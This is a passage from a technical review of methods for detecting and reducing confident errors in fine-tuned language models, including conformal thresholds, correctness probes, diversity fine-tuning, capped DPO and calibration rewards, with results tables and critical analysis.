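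With the target error rate set at 15%, the method's actual rates were 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice dataset. It kept 46.2% and 58.7% of the answers, respectively, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than a more cautious statistical bound did. Both models were instruction-tuned, so enough of the signal remained after fine-tuning to meet the target while keeping a useful share of the answers.

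The guarantee is only asymptotic, and it requires the labelled questions and the later ones to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Fine-tuning breaks this condition because the old scores and labels describe a different model. Lin and Dong warn that a threshold chosen for one model may fail for another. An operator therefore has to grade new answers after each round of fine-tuning, but does not have to train the model further. With 500 labelled questions and 50% coverage, a measured risk of 15% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

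If fine-tuning has damaged the ranking, the new threshold still protects users from errors, but only by answering fewer questions.

### Changing the prompt or the decoding

Huang and colleagues tested five ways to catch confident errors without retraining. They used 4,422 answers that four fine-tuned models had given with a probability of at least 0.95, half of them right and half wrong. One method adds an instruction to reply "I do not know" when unsure. Another shows the model its own answer and asks it to check. A third samples five answers and abstains if fewer than 60% agree. A fourth, DoLa, subtracts part of an earlier layer's logits from the final ones, which is meant to bring out factual knowledge that emerges late in the network. The last applies a threshold to entropy.

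The table shows the share of confident errors each method removed, then the share of right answers it kept. The first row is a control that repeats ordinary decoding.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.7%, 99.8% | 0.5%, 100% | 3.2%, 99.7% | 0.5%, 98.8% |
| "I do not know" prompt | 7.8%, 97.2% | 74.8%, 65.2% | 5.0%, 98.7% | 18.3%, 92.0% |
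| Checking its own answer | 6.8%, 99.2% | 6.0%, 99.3% | 13.4%, 93.6% | 99.5%, 1.9% |
| Agreement of five samples | 6.3%, 99.0% | 1.5%, 100% | 5.2%, 99.5% | 4.6%, 98.6% |
| DoLa | 6.2%, 99.5% | 5.7%, 80.5% | 3.4%, 99.0% | 2.2%, 98.3% |
| Entropy, fixed threshold | 42.0%, 83.5% | 28.2%, 88.5% | 60.1%, 67.1% | 65.1%, 53.5% |
| Entropy, tuned threshold | 8.3%, 97.7% | 7.7%, 98.3% | 7.4%, 98.7% | 4.8%, 99.0% |

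The researchers decided in advance that a method must keep at least 97% of the correct answers. No method that met this condition removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Part of that reduction is an artefact, because the control, which used no defence, also "removed" 3.7% of Mistral's errors.

This condition is demanding, however. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a score with an AUROC of 0.7 would remove only 13% of errors while losing 3% of right answers, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 would remove 47% at the same loss. A score that removes 8% of errors could therefore rank answers weakly but still be useful to an operator willing to answer fewer questions.

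The "I do not know" prompt failed the 97% condition on Qwen, but it removed three quarters of the confident errors while keeping 65.2% of the right answers. If it had the same effect on all of Qwen's answers above 0.95 in the main comparison, 55% of them would remain, and the risk would fall from 25.6% to about 12%. This result is hard to see in the paper's shorter summary, which pairs the 65.2% retention with a 5.6% reduction in errors and attributes both to LLaMA 3 8B.

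The same prompt had almost no effect on LLaMA 3.1, and asking Tulu 3 to check its answers made it reject nearly all of them. These methods need no labels for training, but an operator needs labelled answers to find out which one works on a given model.

Among answers with confidence above 0.95, withholding the least confident fifth raised accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points for Mistral and 5.5 for Qwen. Withholding the least confident 30% raised it by 4.5 and 8.2 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training cannot undo the damage. But they did not run the same tests on the base models' confident answers, so the results don't show that fine-tuning made these errors harder to catch.

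Retrieval can correct errors that a system has already flagged. The researchers took questions that Mistral had answered confidently but wrongly, and added passages containing the right answer to the prompt. Mistral then got 866 right and 407 wrong. After subtracting the corrections produced by a change of format alone, they put the gain at 57.3%. The experiment started with known errors, so it doesn't help with finding them, and real retrieval would not always return the right passage.

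### Adding a correctness probe

In the previous section, a refitted probe kept working after accuracy training had made semantic entropy less reliable at low coverage. Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe can also help where entropy fails in four released models. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B were instruction-tuned, but the paper doesn't specify whether Gemma 3 4B was.

The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt, so it predicts whether the answer will be correct before the model generates any of it. A second logistic regression combines the probe's output with an entropy score. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Of each 1,000, they used 700 for training, 150 for setting thresholds and 150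 for testing.

The evidence for using a probe is clearest among Qwen's TriviaQA answers with almost no semantic entropy. The probe gave these answers widely varying risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. The activations therefore contained information about errors that ten sampled answers did not reveal.

The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, the probe and the two combined, in that order.

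| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884, 0.813, 0.863 | 0.737, 0.669, 0.702 | 0.688, 0.642, 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844, 0.888, 0.910 | 0.717, 0.709, 0.722 | 0.648, 0.671, 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752, 0.752, 0.785 | 0.777, 0.746, 0.761 | 0.701, 0.755, 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823, 0.750, 0.796 | 0.811, 0.759, 0.791 | 0.772, 0.569, 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, the probe was better for Qwen, semantic entropy was better for Llama and Ministral, and the two tied for Gemma. Their scores correlated at only 0.34 to 0.54, which suggests that they detect partly different errors.

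The paper reports that the combination consistently improves AUROC over the entropy scores alone. That is true on average for mean log-probability, whose AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.646 to 0.806. But adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the twelve cases in the table. AUROC improved in all three Qwen cases and got worse in all six Llama and Ministral cases. E-AURC, which measures the whole risk-coverage curve, improved in seven of the twelve cases.

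Adding the probe to semantic entropy can make the score worse, likely because the researchers trained the probe and the combination on the same 700 questions. A probe looks more accurate on questions it has already seen, so the combination gives it too much weight. The paper acknowledges this bias and calls it mild, but the results for Ministral on MedicalQA suggest that it can be large. The probe alone had an AUROC of only 0.569 there, and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Fitting the combination on separate questions would probably avoid much of this loss.

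#### Meeting a target error rate

The researchers also tested whether a system delivers the error rate an operator asks for. For each target between 5% and 30%, they chose a threshold on the 150 calibration questions and measured the actual error rate on the test questions. Target calibration error is the average absolute difference between the target and actual rates. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.189 over the four models for mean log-probability, 0.084 for semantic entropy, 0.061 for the probe and 0.053 for semantic entropy with the probe.

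The probe also helped with Ministral on BioASQ, where entropy scores alone could not bring the risk below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding the probe lowered this minimum risk and brought actual error rates closer to strict targets. With semantic entropy, target calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.071 to 0.061. The minimum risk is uncertain because 10% coverage of 150 questions is only 15 answers, and one more error among them raises the risk by almost 7 percentage points.

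The researchers note that MedicalQA is the exception. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the average target calibration error there from 0.411 to 0.494. The models answered only 17% to 23% of these questions correctly, and the researchers think this low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate.

Many of the MedicalQA values, however, seem to come from systems that declined every question. When a system does this at every target, the study uses the model's overall error rate in place of the missing risk. Gemma was wrong on 82.7% of the questions, and the average target is 17.5%, so declining everything gives a score of about 0.65. Six of the seven methods tested on Gemma scored 0.657. A system that declines every question because it cannot meet a 30% error limit has arguably done what the operator asked, but it gets the same score as one that answers everything.

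The study includes no base models, so it cannot show that fine-tuning created the zero-entropy group. Liu's comparison makes that plausible for Qwen, since the tuned Qwen3 14B's sampled answers all fell into one cluster on far more questions than its base version's did. The repair requires access to the activations and several hundred graded answers for each model and dataset. Combining it with semantic entropy also requires the ten samples.

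### Training the model to vary its answers

Fine-tuning can also be used to try to restore variation among sampled answers. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. They therefore trained models on many wordings of each correct answer. A language model wrote the paraphrases one at a time, with the earlier ones in its prompt, and a second check discarded any set in which the paraphrases differed in meaning.

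This should spread the probabilities because, when a prompt appears equally often with nine different targets, log loss is lowest if the model gives each a probability of one ninth. The researchers also tried DPO, with a list of varied paraphrases as the preferred response and a list of near-identical ones as the rejected response.

The experiment tested three instruction-tuned models (Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. The next table shows the results averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

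| Further training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| DPO on varied lists | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Both paraphrase methods | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also produced about half of the largest gain, and it raised the AUROC in eight of the nine pairs. This agrees with Hu and colleagues, who found that a short round of task training improved semantic entropy in instruction-tuned models. But fine-tuning also lowered accuracy in eight of the nine pairs. If many of the new errors had high entropy, they would raise the AUROC without helping users. Conversely, the AUROC can fall when training corrects the easiest errors.

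DPO on varied lists gives better evidence for the repair, because AUROC rose by 0.034 on average and accuracy did not fall. The individual results are noisier. Each test set apparently had 400 questions, since all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/400. At that size, an AUROC has a standard error of around 0.025.

Li and colleagues reported the share of errors that pass a threshold letting through 80% of right answers, but not the risk at a fixed coverage. On SQuAD, supervised fine-tuning on paraphrases lowered this share from 30.3% to 22.4%. The drop was larger on NQ-Open, where the share was 33.7% before this training and 19.0% after it. If 30% of answers are right, roughly the accuracy of Mistral and LLaMA on NQ-Open, the drop on that dataset would reduce risk from about 50% to 36%. Coverage would also fall, from 48% to 37%, so some of the improvement comes from answering fewer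 questions.

Before training, a model answered "Orange" in all nine samples when asked for the colour of the Denver Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50. The right answer is white. After training, it gave silver and blue, deep blue, crimson and gold, and several other wrong combinations. When asked what substance produces oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis, it repeated "Water" before training and described water in different ways afterwards.

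The training data contained only paraphrases of right answers and did not indicate which questions the model would get wrong. Yet entropy over meanings rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, so the model must have kept some information that distinguished them, even where its samples had been identical. A likely explanation is that rephrasing preserves a fact the model has learned well but changes an answer it favors only weakly.

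Raising the sampling temperature did not have the same effect. For the models without further training, the average AUROC was 0.712 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.710 at 1.0 and 0.704 at 1.2 with twelve samples instead of nine. This supports Liu's finding that a higher temperature doesn't undo the agreement between samples. The tuned models did better at both higher temperatures, by 0.002 to 0.164, although this comparison uses whichever tuned version scored best on each dataset.

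More variety can also cause false alarms. Some NQ-Open questions, such as what characterised American society after the Second World War, have several acceptable answers. Semantic entropy counts different correct answers as disagreement, and training a model to vary its answers may make this worse. The method also requires known answers, nine paraphrases of each training question, and several samples for every question a user asks.

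### Limiting how far DPO can go

The derivation of DPO showed that its loss keeps rewarding a larger margin between two responses, however large the margin already is. Huang and colleagues tested a version that stops doing so at a limit:

$$L = -\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\ M_{max})\bigr), \qquad M_{max} = M_0\,e^{-\gamma H_{ref}/\ln|V|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin, $H_{ref}$ is the reference model's entropy at the first token, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds the limit, the pair's loss is constant, so its gradient is zero. The limit is lower when $H_{ref}$ is higher, so training should stop sooner on questions the model can't answer.

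The limit is loose enough to easily allow near certainty on a short factual answer. With the paper's values of $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$ and the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin can reach 38 when the reference model is certain. Even when every token is equally likely, it can reach 14, which changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 1.2 million. The limit therefore mainly prevents very long training from continuing to widen the margin for each pair.

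The ten-epoch experiment on Mistral 7B is consistent with this interpretation. It used 3,000 preference pairs and counted the wrong answers that had a probability of at least 0.95 on the same 22,267 questions. Two of the paper's tables give different figures for epochs 2, 3 and 5, so the table below leaves those epochs out.

| Epochs | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, limited DPO | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, limited DPO |
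|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight epochs, the limit had prevented 850 (35%) of the confident errors. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about one percentage point with standard DPO but stayed the same with the limit. The limit requires no additional labels, and it adds little computation because DPO already runs the reference model.

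However, the starting model in this experiment was already instruction-tuned and made 1,615 confident errors before any further DPO, compared with 97 for the pre-trained Mistral in the main comparison. Ten epochs of DPO with the limit reduced the starting model's count by 8%. The limit prevents most of the additional damage from prolonged DPO but leaves nearly all of the earlier increase in place.

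Simpler changes also prevent much of the damage. One epoch of standard DPO produced 1,630 confident errors, only slightly more than before training. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the count to 1,595, almost the same as the 1,593 with the limit at that $\beta$. Making the limit depend on entropy may not matter much. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO gave 153 confident errors, a fixed limit gave 142, and the entropy-dependent versions gave 138 to 143.

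The limit's benefit depends on whether DPO widens the margin between the two highest logits. A Tulu 3 model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning made 132 confident errors after two epochs of standard DPO, compared with 94 with the limit. On Qwen3 8B, the margin stayed at about 2.2 under standard DPO, and the limit made no useful difference (3.4% more confident errors than without it). These results support the idea that the limit works by stopping the margin from growing. But the released Qwen3 8B makes 35 times as many confident errors as its base model, so the Qwen3 result also shows that a limit applied in later training can't repair existing overconfidence.

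#### Fewer confident errors or a better ranking

Counting confident errors doesn't show whether the ranking improved, but two other results in the paper give some evidence. After one epoch from the instruction-tuned Mistral, both versions of DPO gave 10,603 answers above 0.95. At this coverage, the risk was 15.4% with standard DPO and 15.0% with the limit. Starting from a Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning, coverage was almost equal, and the risk was 12.7% with standard DPO and 12.0% with the limit. The paper does not report the number of confident right answers after ten epochs, when the difference should be larger.

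The second result is the AUROC among answers above 0.95:

| Score | Reference model | Standard DPO | Limited DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of five samples | 0.535 | 0.508 | 0.658 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.714 |
| Entropy of the output distribution | 0.686 | 0.615 | 0.781 |

If these figures are right, standard DPO made every score worse than it was before training, and limited DPO made every score better. The first result fits the theory, but the second is surprising because there is no obvious reason why limiting further sharpening would improve the ranking. The paper doesn't state how many epochs the models were trained for. Each model also has its own set of answers above 0.95, so the columns may compare different questions.

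The correctness probes changed much less, with an AUROC in the second-to-last layer of 0.804 after ten epochs of standard DPO and 0.823 with the limit. Together with the table, this suggests that DPO mainly weakens the link between what the network computes about an answer and the probability it gives that answer. Jin and colleagues' entropy term may preserve the same link in reinforcement learning, since it kept a wider gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers.

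### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A calibration reward trains the model to report its confidence alongside its answer. Damani and colleagues propose rewards of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A simple version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that outcome and the stated confidence $c$. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

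$$q - \bigl[q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2\bigr]$$

The expected reward is highest when $c = q$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. This maximum is $q^2$, which increases with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Such a reward doesn't restore entropy. For the earlier questions, where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns 0.36 on average for answering A and 0.16 for answering B. Sampling the two answers in proportion to their frequencies earns 0.28, so the reward still favours putting all the probability on A, just as accuracy training does. However, the model now also reports 60% confidence, and an operator can apply a threshold to that number.

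Calibration rewards therefore replace the entropy signal and leave the sharpening as it is. They use the same graded answers as accuracy training, and the system needs only one response per question. Che and colleagues' combined reward worked with confidence scores from a probe. A stated confidence would also have to generalise to new questions, and the calculation above doesn't guarantee this.

### Using the base model's confidence

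Since base models are often better calibrated, an operator could let the fine-tuned model answer and use the base model to decide whether to show the answer. The base model can score the answer without generating any text, using the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens given the question.

The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows why this could work. In the earlier examples, training raised the favoured answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.92 on one question and from 0.9 to 0.99996 on another. The base model's probabilities for the same answers are still 0.6 and 0.9, so the old threshold of 0.8 would separate the two questions. This method requires one extra pass through a second model. If the fine-tuning used a low-rank adapter, the operator can recover the base model by switching the adapter off.

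The method should work worst on answers that fine-tuning has changed. If fine-tuning corrected an error, the base model may give the corrected answer a low probability. It may also give a right answer a low probability because the answer is worded like a chat assistant's reply, which base models rarely write. Scoring only the answer, without the surrounding sentence, would reduce the second problem.

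In a related test in the opposite direction, Li and colleagues used semantic entropy from the models they had trained for variety to predict errors in the original instruction-tuned models' answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.616 to 0.768, so one version's uncertainty helps predict another version's errors. It predicted them better than the original model's own semantic entropy on all three datasets for Qwen and on NQ-Open for Mistral, but worse in the other five cases. Its average AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.692 against 0.712.
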